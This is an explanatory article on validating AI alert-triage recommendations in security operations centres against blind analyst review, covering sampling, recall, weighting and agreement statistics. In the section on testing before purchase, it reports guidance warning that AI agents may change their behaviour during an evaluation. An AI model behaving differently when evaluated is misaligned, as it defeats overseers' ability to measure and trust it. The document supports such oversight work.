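# Periodic validation of AI security recommendations against experienced human judgement: methods and limits

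## What does it mean to validate an AI's security recommendations against human judgement?

Periodic validation checks an AI system that is already in use. An organisation periodically takes a sample of the AI's recommendations, has experienced people decide the same cases, and compares the two sets of answers. In cybersecurity, the recommendations are about how to handle possible attacks, including whether a warning deserves attention, which software flaw to repair first, and whether to cut a machine off from the network. The result helps the organisation decide how much it can leave to the AI.

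The usual setting is a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Hubbard, who writes for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes the core work of every SOC as gathering data, spotting threats in it, triaging alerts, investigating the serious ones and responding to real attacks. An alert is a notice from a detection tool that some activity may be an attack. Triage is the first decision on an alert, whether to close it as harmless or escalate it for investigation.

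### One alert from start to finish

A login from an unusual country can trigger a security alert. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts*, a manual for one of the company's cloud security products, calls this alert "Activity from infrequent country". The detection tool first spends seven days recording where an organisation's users normally connect from. It then raises an alert when activity comes from a place that no user has visited recently or ever.

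Suppose the account belongs to an accountant in Copenhagen and the login comes from São Paulo. The detection tool raises an alert based only on the unfamiliar location. An AI triage system then gathers more evidence, such as the device and browser, the network address, what the account did after the login, and perhaps a travel booking. It finds that the login came from the accountant's usual laptop and that the accountant had booked a flight to Brazil, so it recommends closing the alert. In some SOCs, an analyst reads the recommendation and decides whether to close the alert. In others, the AI closes it without anyone looking at it, and this is called an auto-closed alert.

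An analyst working the case by hand would check much the same things. Microsoft advises comparing the operating system, browser and address with the user's known devices, and checking what data the account may have downloaded. If someone else was using the account, the analyst suspends it and resets the password. If the accountant really is in Brazil, the analyst dismisses the alert and excludes the accountant from future ones. Wrongly dismissing the alert would leave an intruder in the account, and wrongly suspending the account would lock the accountant out of email while abroad.

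The labels need to be settled before anyone counts how often the AI and the reviewer agree. For this alert, Microsoft classifies a genuine trip as a "benign true positive", meaning suspicious but not malicious. In the same manual, it classifies a genuine trip as a "false positive" for a neighbouring alert, which fires when one user appears in two distant places too quickly. An AI and a reviewer can therefore agree about what happened and still choose different labels. The simplest rule for validation is to ask whether somebody hostile was behind the activity, so that a genuine trip counts as harmless under either label.

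### Kinds of recommendation

A recommendation to close or escalate an alert is the easiest to validate because there are only two possible answers. Severity ratings are harder because some mismatches are larger than others. If an analyst rates an incident "critical", an AI that rates it "high" is closer than one that rates it "low", but a simple count of matches would treat both as equally wrong.

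Setting patching priorities means ranking several thousand known software flaws by how soon the organisation should repair them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), in guidance on AI in cyber defence, suggests that an AI can weigh severity ratings, the availability of working exploits, threat intelligence and the operational impact of an attack. Competent people weigh these factors differently. A disagreement over whether a flaw ranks third or fifth may not matter, but a disagreement over whether it ranks third or three-hundredth does.

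Whether a containment action, such as isolating a machine or suspending an account, is right depends on the business as well as the attack. An analyst may agree that a payroll server is under attack but still refuse to disconnect it on payday. A comparison that records only "disagreed" doesn't show whether the analyst rejected the AI's assessment of the attack or only the action it recommended.

The AI may also write an investigation report, which contains dozens of separate claims about who did what and when. A reviewer has to check those claims against the logs and look for what the report leaves out. A report can reach the right verdict from evidence that does not support it, so agreement on the verdict is only weak evidence that the report is sound.

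Practitioners trust AI more for some of these tasks than for others. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports answers from 536 security and IT professionals whose organisations use AI or plan to. Asked where they were confident in AI decisions without human involvement, 49% chose threat classification, 40% vulnerability prioritisation and 37% alert triage. Only 30% chose confirming that a threat is real, which the rest of the response depends on.

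### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose an AI triages 1,000 alerts, 20 of which come from real attacks, and suppose for the moment that somebody knows which 20.

| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI escalates | 15 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 60 |
| AI closes | 5 (false negatives) | 935 (true negatives) | 940 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A true positive is a real attack that the AI escalates, and a false negative is a real attack that it closes. A false positive is a harmless alert that it escalates, and a true negative is a harmless alert that it closes. Closing the São Paulo alert would be a false negative if a thief had logged in.

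Recall is the share of real attacks that the AI labels as attacks, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of cases labelled as attacks that are real attacks, here 15 out of 60, or 25%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real attacks, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the AI. If a noisy new detection rule raises the number of alerts to 10,000, but the 20 attacks and the AI stay the same, the AI still catches 15 attacks. If it also escalates the same share of harmless alerts as before (45 out of 980, about 4.6%), it now escalates about 458 of them. Recall stays at 75%, but precision falls from 25% to about 3%, although the AI is no worse at telling attacks from harmless activity.

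### Agreeing with an expert and being right

In practice, the SOC has no list of the 20 attacks. Ground truth, meaning what actually happened, may stay unknown for months or forever. Periodic validation therefore uses a reference judgement instead, usually an experienced analyst's decision. The columns of the table then show what the analyst called an attack and what the analyst called harmless, so recall and precision measure agreement with the analyst rather than with ground truth.

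Suppose an analyst reviews all 1,000 alerts and recognises the 15 attacks that the AI escalated and one of the five that it closed, but mistakes the other four for harmless. The analyst counts 16 attacks, of which the AI found 15, so measured recall is 94% when the true figure is 75%. The comparison would not reveal the four attacks that both missed.

The AI and the analyst can both miss the same attack. For example, a thief might capture a travelling accountant's password on a hotel network in São Paulo and log in from the same city. If the AI and the analyst both see the accountant's flight booking, attribute the unfamiliar device to the trip, and close the alert, the comparison records a match.

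The comparison can also count a correct answer against the AI. If the AI escalates because of a forwarding rule hidden in the mailbox, and the analyst overlooks the rule, the comparison records the escalation as a false positive. Agreement is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the expert is correct, and experienced analysts miss things and disagree with one another.

### Approval, testing before purchase, and validation in use

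Organisations check AI at several points, and it is easy to take one kind of check for another.

Approval happens before a recommendation takes effect. If the AI proposes suspending an accountant's account, the account stays active until an analyst approves the suspension. The Australian Cyber Security Centre asks for human approval of high-impact actions and of actions that change the state of a system. It would limit autonomous action to steps that are narrow, reversible and approved in advance. Its *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies on AI that acts with little supervision, adds that system designers or operators, not the AI, should decide which actions need approval.

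Having analysts approve an AI's proposals protects individual cases, but the approval rate is a poor measure of the AI's performance. A 97% approval rate does not show that the AI was right 97% of the time, because the analysts saw its answer before deciding and the log contains only the cases it put forward. An attack that the AI wrongly auto-closed would be missing from the log.

Testing before purchase helps an organisation decide whether to adopt a product. The Australian agency considers vendor claims, demonstrations and limited testing insufficient for that decision. It asks organisations to test tools in their own environment before production use, under conditions that include noisy data, incomplete information and malicious activity. Even a thorough test covers only one version of the product and the attacks of one period. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns, in its guidance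 on agents, that agents running on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

Periodic validation uses decisions that the AI has already made in live work. Because the organisation draws the sample afterwards, the AI has no cue about which cases will be reviewed, and the sample can include alerts that the AI closed without human involvement. However, this means that mistakes may be found long after they are made. If a review in March finds an intruder whose alert the AI closed in January, the intruder has had two months to act. An organisation that lets an AI wipe servers therefore still needs to require approval before a wipe, however good its validation results are.

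### How widely SOCs use AI, and how they check it

Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools: 36% as a defined part of SOC operations and 43% outside any defined workflow. The most common approach, at 38%, is to use a vendor's tool without customising it, while 31% customise tools and 20% build their own. The main survey had 444 respondents in monitoring or security operations roles, and a parallel survey went to 69 senior executives. The percentages are shares of respondents, so they are only a rough guide to the share of SOCs.

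Informal use of AI does not appear to be shrinking. The SANS Institute reported that in 2025, 40% of SOCs used AI outside their defined operations and 42% used it without customisation. Crowley worries less about bad AI than about AI failing unnoticed: "The risk is that no one will know when it does."

In Bromiley's survey, 52% of practitioners run periodic reviews of their AI, 49% examine its performance after incidents, 41% run it in parallel with traditional systems and 29% compare it with industry benchmarks. Periodic review is the most common of these methods, but the term could mean an analyst re-deciding a sample of closed alerts without seeing the AI's answers, or a quarterly meeting about a dashboard.

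The metrics suggest that the weaker version is common. Among the same practitioners, 45% track savings in time and cost, 37% track precision and only 25% track recall, probably partly because recall takes more work to calculate. In the example above, a team can calculate precision from the true status of the 60 escalated alerts, which analysts were going to investigate anyway, but for recall it also has to find the attacks among the 940 closed ones. A team that tracks precision alone learns how much investigation time it wasted but nothing about the attacks that the AI dismissed. About two-thirds of Bromiley's respondents said that an AI security tool had misdirected them at least once in the previous 12 months, so errors are not rare.

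### What official guidance asks for

The Australian guidance on AI in cyber defence dates from 27 May 2026. The New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the Canadian, British and New Zealand agencies as co-authors. The agencies ask organisations to verify AI outputs against evidence and context before acting on them, to monitor the AI's performance continuously, and to watch for degradation as data and threats change. If outputs become unreliable, the organisation should review the tool's role and configuration. The agencies include overreliance on AI and "oversight fatigue" among the risks. They also provide questions for vendors, including how a product counters automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own evidence contradicts it.

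The agencies prefer evidence as the standard, which is a stronger test than an analyst's agreement, but they are vaguer about how to apply it. In their example of AI in a SOC, an organisation grows confident over time that its platform suppresses false positives and surfaces the alerts that matter. The example includes no measurement to support that confidence, and analysts could miss an attack if the platform suppressed the alert for it.

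In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, with agencies from five other countries, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as generators and water treatment plants. People can often check AI output independently in these settings by measuring the equipment's physical state. The agencies recommend training staff to test AI output against alternative sources such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. They also warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode the manual skills operators need when the AI fails. A reviewer who has lost those skills is also less able to catch the AI's errors.

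This guidance goes somewhat further on measurement than the guidance on cyber defence. It recommends that operators know what false positives and false negatives to expect, know how the false positives compare with the base rate of true positives, and set thresholds below which the system reverts to non-AI operation. The agencies' worked example, a fictional project to predict generator failures, has targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness, but no target for the share of failures that the AI must catch.

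Neither document specifies how often to validate, how large a sample to use or how to compare an AI's decisions with those of analysts. The closest guidance is "regular review sessions" in the operational technology document and the repeated advice to monitor continuously. This is broad enough that a SOC could claim to follow it by reassessing ten closed alerts a quarter or five hundred a week.

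## How is a periodic comparison set up, and how many cases does it need?

In a validation round, the team first writes a rule for what counts as one decision. It then draws a sample of cases, has analysts decide them again without seeing the AI's answers, and estimates how many attacks the AI missed. SOCs that already do parts of this have mostly borrowed their methods from factory inspection. American courts have written more detailed protocols because they must decide how a party to a lawsuit can show that its software did not discard relevant documents.

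### Fixing the decision and drawing the sample

For triage, the team compares the AI's decision to close or escalate each alert with a reviewer's judgement of whether somebody hostile was behind the activity. The team also has to decide what counts as one case. If a phishing campaign sets off 40 alerts and the AI closes all of them, the team could count one miss or 40. Counting attacks is usually better, because the 40 alerts provide little more information than one would, and the usual sample-size formulas assume independent cases. The team also needs a rule for alerts on which the AI reached no verdict, because leaving them out makes an AI that avoids hard cases look better than it is.

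The comparison should score the decision the AI made in live work, so the SOC has to log that decision at the time, along with the AI's version. Rerunning the AI on old alerts would be easier but can give different answers. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, ran its agent ten times and found standard deviations of 1 to 3 percentage points across its measures. A rerun in March would also use March's version of the AI, which may differ from the one that closed the alert in January.

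The sample has to be random, because an analyst who picks cases by hand will lean towards alerts that look interesting, and the AI's mistakes may be among the dull ones. At InfoGuard, a Swiss company that runs a SOC for its customers, software picks cases at random each calendar week and takes a larger share of critical cases than of minor ones (Bortoluzzi, 2026, *AI Analyses in the SOC*).

It also helps to divide alerts by type before sampling. The agent in *SIR-Bench* correctly dismissed 83% of the false alarms in misconfiguration cases but only 61% in brute-force cases, which involve repeated password guessing. A sample that happened to contain mostly one type would misrepresent the agent's overall performance.

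### Why auto-closed alerts belong in the sample

In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, only the 60 that the AI escalated get a human label. A team that calculates recall from those labels finds 15 attacks, all escalated by the AI, and reports 100%. The true figure is 75% because the AI closed five other attacks, and the team would still report 100% if the AI had closed 50.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered it while advising a company that made very small loans. Human loan officers had decided the applications, and the company had repayment records only for the loans they approved. It could therefore check whether the AI would have been right to refuse a loan that an officer had approved, but not whether it would have been right to approve an application that an officer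 had refused. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same gap in bail decisions, which determine what courts can later observe about a defendant.

A SOC can fill in missing labels more easily than a lender can. A refused loan never produces a repayment record, but a closed alert usually leaves logs that an analyst can review later. The labels stay missing only if nobody funds that review.

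Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises because doctors usually give the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through a hypothetical cancer screening of 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five have cancer. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan appears to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan catches only 57%.

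This mistake is common even in published research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Escalated and closed alerts need the same review. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate at both detecting a condition and ruling it out. A SOC would make the same error if it spent two hours investigating each escalated alert and five minutes on each closed one.

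Even a perfect sample of alerts omits attacks that raised no alert. Recall here therefore means the percentage of attacks with alerts that the AI escalated. The SOC needs other tests to measure how many attacks its detection tools miss.

### Reviewing the cases blind

Before the review, the team removes the AI's verdict, confidence score and written summary, and anything else that reveals the verdict, such as a ticket marked "closed", to guard against automation bias. The team also shuffles escalated and closed alerts into one queue. If a queue contained only closed alerts, the analyst would know the AI's answer to every case.

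A 2018 order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, set out this kind of blind review. The parties could use software to decide which documents lawyers needed to read. To check the result, a party had to draw 500 documents that the review had found relevant, 500 that a human reviewer had rejected, and 2,000 that the software had excluded without anyone reading them. A lawyer who knew the case then judged the relevance of all 3,000, mixed together with no sign of which group each came from. Two-thirds of the sample therefore came from the group that corresponds to auto-closed alerts.

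The reviewer should first see only the evidence that was available when the AI decided. Suppose a reviewer in March looks at the São Paulo login from January, and the accountant's password turned up for sale in February. If they know about the sale, they will probably call the login an attack and blame the AI for missing something nobody could have known in January. They should record a verdict on the January evidence, then open the later evidence and record a second one. The first verdict is a fairer test of the AI's judgement, though the second is closer to ground truth.

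The January evidence should include everything the AI could have looked up, even records it never opened. If the AI never checked the mailbox for forwarding rules and the reviewer sees only what the AI collected, the reviewer will miss any such rule too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. With those logs, a team can tell whether the AI failed to find a piece of evidence or misread it. The SOC also has to save the underlying records, because reviewers can't reconstruct a January login in a quarterly review if the mailbox logs expire after 30 days.

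### Two analysts and an adjudicator

Two analysts who did not work on the original alert should then decide each case without talking to each other. If they disagree, a more senior analyst decides, with more time and evidence. Some cases will stay unresolved, and the team should record them that way, because forcing a verdict would make the reference look more certain than it is.

One way to save analyst time is to have a single analyst review each case and send it to an adjudicator only if the analyst disagrees with the AI. Medical statisticians call this discrepant resolution or discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* devotes an appendix to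 the method's problems.

The bias favours the AI, because reviewing only the disagreements can raise its score but never lower it. Suppose the AI and one analyst agree on 360 of 400 cases, and the adjudicator sides with the AI in 25 of the 40 disagreements. The AI's score rises from 90% to 96%. If the AI and the analyst were both wrong in ten of the 360 cases they agreed on, correcting those would lower the score to about 94%, but nobody reviews them.

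When two analysts judge each case, the case goes to an adjudicator if they disagree with each other, regardless of the AI's answer. The team should also send the adjudicator a random sample of cases on which the analysts agreed, because this is the only way to learn how often both were wrong.

### Recording the reason for each error

The team reveals the AI's answer and marks the errors only after the reference judgement is final. It then assigns each error a cause and a severity. *AI Decision Review Guidelines*, a review procedure freely available online, suggests causes such as missed context, misread log data and a recommendation that breaks policy. The reviewer also records any missing fact, for example that an address belonged to a known business partner.

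Bortoluzzi sorts errors into three classes by severity. Class A covers errors that can cause real harm, such as overlooking a serious incident. Class B covers serious faults with no immediate security consequence, such as an incomprehensible justification, and Class C covers procedural slips. A case with several faults is classified by its worst one, so that many formatting problems can't obscure a missed attack.

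### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the AI closed 10,000 alerts last quarter, and reviewers checked 300 of them at random and found no missed attacks. If a share *p* of all the closures were missed attacks, the chance of finding none in 300 would be (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/300, or 1%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the closures were missed attacks, which could still mean about 100 missed attacks among the 10,000 closures.

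Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After zero events in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials and adds that readers should ask how thorough the search for harm was. The same question applies here, because if the reviewers recognise only half of the missed attacks they examine, the bound doubles to about 2%, or 200 attacks.

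An AI can also have poor recall even when a low share of its closures are wrong. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) therefore reports two figures: the share of closures that are correct, which it calls negative predictive value, and the share of attacks that the AI dismisses. In the example of 1,000 alerts, 935 of the 940 closures were correct, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.5% figure even though the AI dismissed a quarter of the attacks.

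The margin of error depends mainly on the number of cases checked, and hardly at all on the percentage of alerts they represent. Tevet, in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, writes that analysts at Intezer, which sells an AI triage system, check a random 5% of alerts each week. Tevet claims 95% confidence and a margin of error below 2%. Five per cent of 48,000 alerts is 2,400, which gives a margin of about two points. Five per cent of 2,000 alerts is 100, which gives a margin of about ten points in the worst case.

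*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of how companies sell document-review software, calls "±2% at 95% confidence" just an obscure way of describing a random sample of 2,400. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the same field on samples of 2,399 for estimating how many relevant documents remained among the unread ones.

A sample of that size is still useful. If reviewers found no missed attacks in 2,400 closures, the upper bound would fall to about 0.125%, or roughly a dozen attacks in 10,000 closures. The two-point margin describes the sample's precision poorly because real attacks may make up less than 2% of alerts.

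Several SOCs take their sample sizes from ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting batches of goods. Peters and Hencinski (2021) describe its use at Expel, a company that runs a SOC for its customers. On a typical day, about 500 alerts reached Expel's analysts, who opened about 33 investigations and handled two or three security incidents. Inspectors checked the human analysts' work on 20 of the 500 alerts, but the arithmetic is the same for an AI. If one of the 500 was a wrongly dismissed attack, a random sample of 20 would have a 1 in 25 chance of including it.

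The standard works better for common faults, such as missing steps in an investigation. It uses an acceptable quality level, which *7 CFR Part 43* of the US Code of Federal Regulations defines as a defect rate at which a batch passes inspection about 95% of the time. The standard was never meant to find one defect in 10,000. For example, a SOC might check 20 closures a week and pass the week if it finds no missed attacks. If 1% of a week's closures were missed attacks, that week would still pass 82% of the time.

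### Weighting an uneven sample

Most teams will want to check some closures more heavily than others. Suppose the AI gives each decision a confidence score, and 9,000 of the 10,000 closures score high and 1,000 score low. The team checks 200 from each group.

| | Closures | Checked | Missed attacks found | Rate | Estimated missed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High confidence | 9,000 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 45 |
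| Low confidence | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 5% | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 11 | | 95 |

The correct estimate is 95 missed attacks. If the team ignored the groups, it would divide 11 by 400, get 2.75%, and estimate 275. That is almost three times the correct figure, because half of the sample came from the tenth of closures where mistakes were most common.

The court in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* prescribed the same method for estimating recall. The party multiplies the rate in each sample by the size of the group it came from, then divides the number of relevant documents it found by the estimated total number of relevant documents. Suppose we estimate from a sample of the escalated alerts that the AI caught 285 real attacks. Its recall is 285 / (285 + 95), or 75%. Using the unweighted figure of 275 missed attacks instead of 95 would give 51%.

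Dropzone AI, another vendor of AI triage, uses weighted averages for a different purpose, to keep any single category, such as phishing or cloud alerts, from dominating its performance figures. That is reasonable for finding weak categories, but a SOC that wants to know how many attacks it missed has to weight each group by its actual size.

The estimate of 95 is also fragile, because 45 of those attacks are extrapolated from a single case. If the reviewers had found no attacks in the high-confidence group, the estimate would be 50 and recall would be 85%; if they had found two, the estimate would be 140 and recall would be 67%.

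Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medicine. In their screening example, changing the number of missed cancers among the biopsied patients from two to one raised the corrected figure from 77% to 87%. They also simulated screening 5,000 people, about a tenth of whom had the definitive test. They set the true accuracy at 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and five corrected estimates from the same population ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. Weighting removes the bias from an uneven sample, but the result will still vary widely if the sample contains only a handful of misses.

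One way to handle this is to set the size of the second sample after seeing the results of the first. In *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia told parties to check 300 documents marked relevant, then sample enough of the rejected documents to estimate recall within three percentage points. It capped the second sample at 2,500 documents, even if that left a wider margin of error.

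Both courts' orders describe a recall estimate of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but they also require the parties to consider what the missed documents contain. A SOC has at least as much reason to consider what it missed, since ten missed advertising programs may matter less than one missed intruder with an administrator's password. The 70% to 80% range comes from litigation and doesn't establish how many missed attacks a SOC can tolerate.

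### Detecting a fall in recall

An organisation also wants to know whether the AI has become worse. Suppose its recall has been 95% and the team wants to notice if it falls to 90%. The team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it happens. The standard formula gives the number of real attacks it needs:

*n* = [1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)]² / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 185

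This assumes the team knows the old figure of 95% exactly. If that figure is an estimate from an earlier round, each round needs about 435 attacks.

Many organisations don't see 185 real attacks in a year. An organisation that sees one a week would need about three and a half years to collect that many. Expel, which sees two or three incidents a day, would need more than two months.

The sample must also contain enough attacks. If 2% of alerts come from attacks, a simple random sample needs about 9,250 alerts to include 185 from attacks. The base rate can be much lower. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, the team would have to review about 1.85 million alerts.

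Medical sample-size tables show the same proportionality. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* gives a sample size of 804 patients for estimating a test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) when half of them have the disease. The same precision requires 8,040 patients when one in 20 has it.

Larger falls in recall take fewer attacks to detect. By the same formula, a fall from 95% to 75% takes only about 16, although the approximation is rough for such a small number. A small organisation can therefore expect to detect a large fall through its reviews, but not a gradual decline. To detect a gradual decline, it can pool its results with those of similar organisations or plant attacks with known answers among the live alerts. Reviewing a few hundred more routine closures will add almost nothing.

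### How often to review, and when to run an extra round

If something breaks the AI the day after a quarterly review, the SOC may not find out for three months. Weekly reviews shorten that delay, but a small weekly sample can miss all but the worst faults. A good compromise is to spread the same work over the quarter, checking about 23 closures a week instead of 300 every three months. If a faulty update causes 10% of the AI's closures to be wrongly closed attacks, one week's sample has a 91% chance of including at least one. At 1%, the chance is only 21%, but the team can still pool 13 weeks to get the quarterly estimate. Dropzone AI uses rolling averages over several periods for a similar reason.

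Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A team that runs a statistical test every week, with a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect two or three alarms a year even if nothing has changed. It should decide in advance how it will respond to an alarm, for example by doubling the size of the next sample.

Bortoluzzi describes such rules, again taken from ISO 2859-1. If reviewers reject batches often, the sample grows and the limits tighten. After a run of good batches, the sample shrinks, and some batches can pass without a detailed check. This saves time, but it suits a factory better than a SOC, because a machine that has made good screws all month will probably do so tomorrow, while an attacker can switch to a technique the AI has never seen. A SOC that cuts its checks after a good run should still check a minimum number of alerts of every type.

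Some events justify an extra round outside the regular schedule. The clearest is a change to the AI, including its model or instructions. Dropzone AI, for example, checks performance after every update. Other good reasons are a new detection rule, a new log source, a sudden jump in the share of alerts the AI closes, and an incident in which the AI had earlier closed a related alert. The team can use the extra round to see whether performance has changed, but finding the cause takes further work.

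The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to prioritise cases in which an agent hit one of its safety limits or a human reviewer refused an action. It also recommends using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's powers. These cases are worth reviewing, but the team must keep them out of the regular error rate. It chose them because something looked wrong, so they will contain more errors than the AI's ordinary work.

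### What a published procedure leaves out

*AI Decision Review Guidelines* shows what a written SOC procedure can look like for reviewing auto-closed alerts, escalated alerts, investigation summaries and automated actions. Analysts check a small random sample from the past 24 hours every day and examine a particular alert type or part of the AI every week. After a significant incident, they review all of the AI's decisions. Among other things, the procedure measures the share of auto-closed alerts that reviewers reverse, so it avoids the worst form of the selective labels problem.

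However, the reviewer sees the AI's decision and marks it correct or incorrect, which is closer to approving the AI's work than to deciding the case from scratch. The procedure has no second reviewer and no adjudication, so one analyst decides whether the AI was wrong. It also doesn't define a "small" sample or include a way to weight the results when the team checks some kinds of alert more than others.

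Under the instructions, reviewers fill in the form when they find a discrepancy or something to improve. The form has a field for a correct decision, but a team that followed the instructions literally would log its disagreements with the AI without counting its agreements. It would know, for example, that the AI made 12 mistakes, but not whether they came from 100 cases or 1,000.

The procedure is better suited to improving the AI than to measuring it. Reviewers suggest changes to the reference documents that the AI consults, such as its list of harmless activity, and a weekly or monthly analysis looks for repeated mistakes. A SOC could keep this process and add a blind random sample to estimate the error rate. Each round would need fresh cases, since the AI may do well on old ones only because the team has added their answers to its documents.

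### The cost in expert hours

Blind double review takes a lot of analyst time. If each analyst needs 15 minutes per case, two analysts will spend a combined 150 hours on 300 cases. If 10% of the cases then go to an adjudicator for half an hour each, the total rises to 165 hours, or about four weeks of one person's work. Reviewing the 9,250 alerts needed to detect a five-point fall in recall would take more than 4,600 hours, or over two years of one person's work.

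Most organisations cannot check every case. Fuchs (2026) says in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that large companies receive upwards of 3,000 alerts a day and that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated. Reviewing 3,000 daily alerts once, at 15 minutes each, would occupy 94 analysts full time. Expel's workload was far smaller, but Peters and Hencinski still decided that having a second analyst check all 33 daily investigations was unsustainable.

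Risk-based sampling puts more analyst hours into cases where mistakes are likely or serious. In the earlier example, the team checked 200 high-confidence and 200 low-confidence closures and found 11 missed attacks that were still worth responding to. Checking 400 closures at random from the whole 10,000 would have taken the same 200 analyst hours and found about four.

However, the uneven sample hardly improves the estimate of total missed attacks. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth, is about 47 missed attacks with either sample. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 9,000 high-confidence closures, where the uneven sample does little to reduce it.

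The savings are larger if the AI's confidence score separates good closures from bad ones more sharply. Suppose missed attacks made up 9% of the low-confidence closures and 0.05% of the high-confidence ones. Checking 200 closures from each group would then estimate the total number of missed attacks about as precisely as checking a random sample of 1,500, and would save roughly 550 analyst hours. To test whether the score is that good, the team has to keep checking high-confidence closures.

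Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, extend this approach to problems where there may be only one positive case in a million. They first model how likely each case is to be positive, then sample cases with unequal probabilities, favouring those whose labels should make the estimate more precise. They update these probabilities as labels come in. Weighting each label to account for its case's chance of selection removes the distortion that unequal sampling would cause. In their experiments, this gave more accurate estimates on average than existing methods for the same number of labels.

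A SOC could use the method to get more from a fixed number of review hours, but it would need somebody who can maintain the statistics, and it would need a good initial guess about where the missed attacks are. That guess is likely to be worst for the attacks that the AI dismisses most confidently.

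## What does a high rate of agreement with analysts show, and what does it hide?

The agreement rate is the share of cases on which the AI and the analyst reach the same decision. It is easy to calculate and explain, and vendors like to quote it. But most alerts in triage are harmless, so an AI can agree with analysts almost all the time and still miss most of the alerts they consider attacks.

### How 98% agreement can go with 20% recall

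Suppose analysts and an AI decide the same 10,000 alerts.

| | Analyst: attack | Analyst: harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI: attack | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| AI: harmless | 80 | 9,780 | 9,860 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The AI and the analysts agree on 9,800 of 10,000 alerts, or 98%, but 9,780 of those are alerts that both considered harmless. The analysts called 100 alerts attacks, and the AI flagged only 20 of them. It flagged 140 alerts in total. Measured against the analysts, its recall is therefore 20% and its precision is 20 out of 140, or 14%.

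An AI that closed every alert without examining it would have a higher agreement rate, 99%, because it would disagree with the analysts only on the 100 alerts they judged to be attacks.

A high agreement rate guarantees good recall only if attacks are common. In the worst case, every disagreement is a missed attack, so recall can be as low as

1 − (1 − agreement rate) / (share of alerts that analysts call attacks)

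With 98% agreement, recall must be at least 96% if analysts label half of the alerts as attacks, and at least 80% if they label a tenth as attacks. If they label 2% or less of the alerts as attacks, recall could be zero.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures agreement after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement rate. The chance rate, *p*ₑ, is the agreement we would expect if each side called the same number of alerts attacks as before but picked them at random. In the example, the analysts call 1% of alerts attacks and the AI calls 1.4% attacks. By chance, both would say "attack" on 0.01 × 0.014, or 0.014% of alerts, and both would say "harmless" on 0.99 × 0.986, or 97.614%. Together that makes 97.628%, so

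κ = (0.98 − 0.97628) / (1 − 0.97628) ≈ 0.16

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The AI that closes everything agrees with analysts 99% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance is also 99%, so its kappa is 0.

Many papers describe kappa values in words using a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, which *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* sets out. Values up to 0.20 count as "slight" agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate", and above 0.80 as "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, and a SOC has no particular reason to use them as a pass mark.

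### When kappa is low although the raters hardly differ

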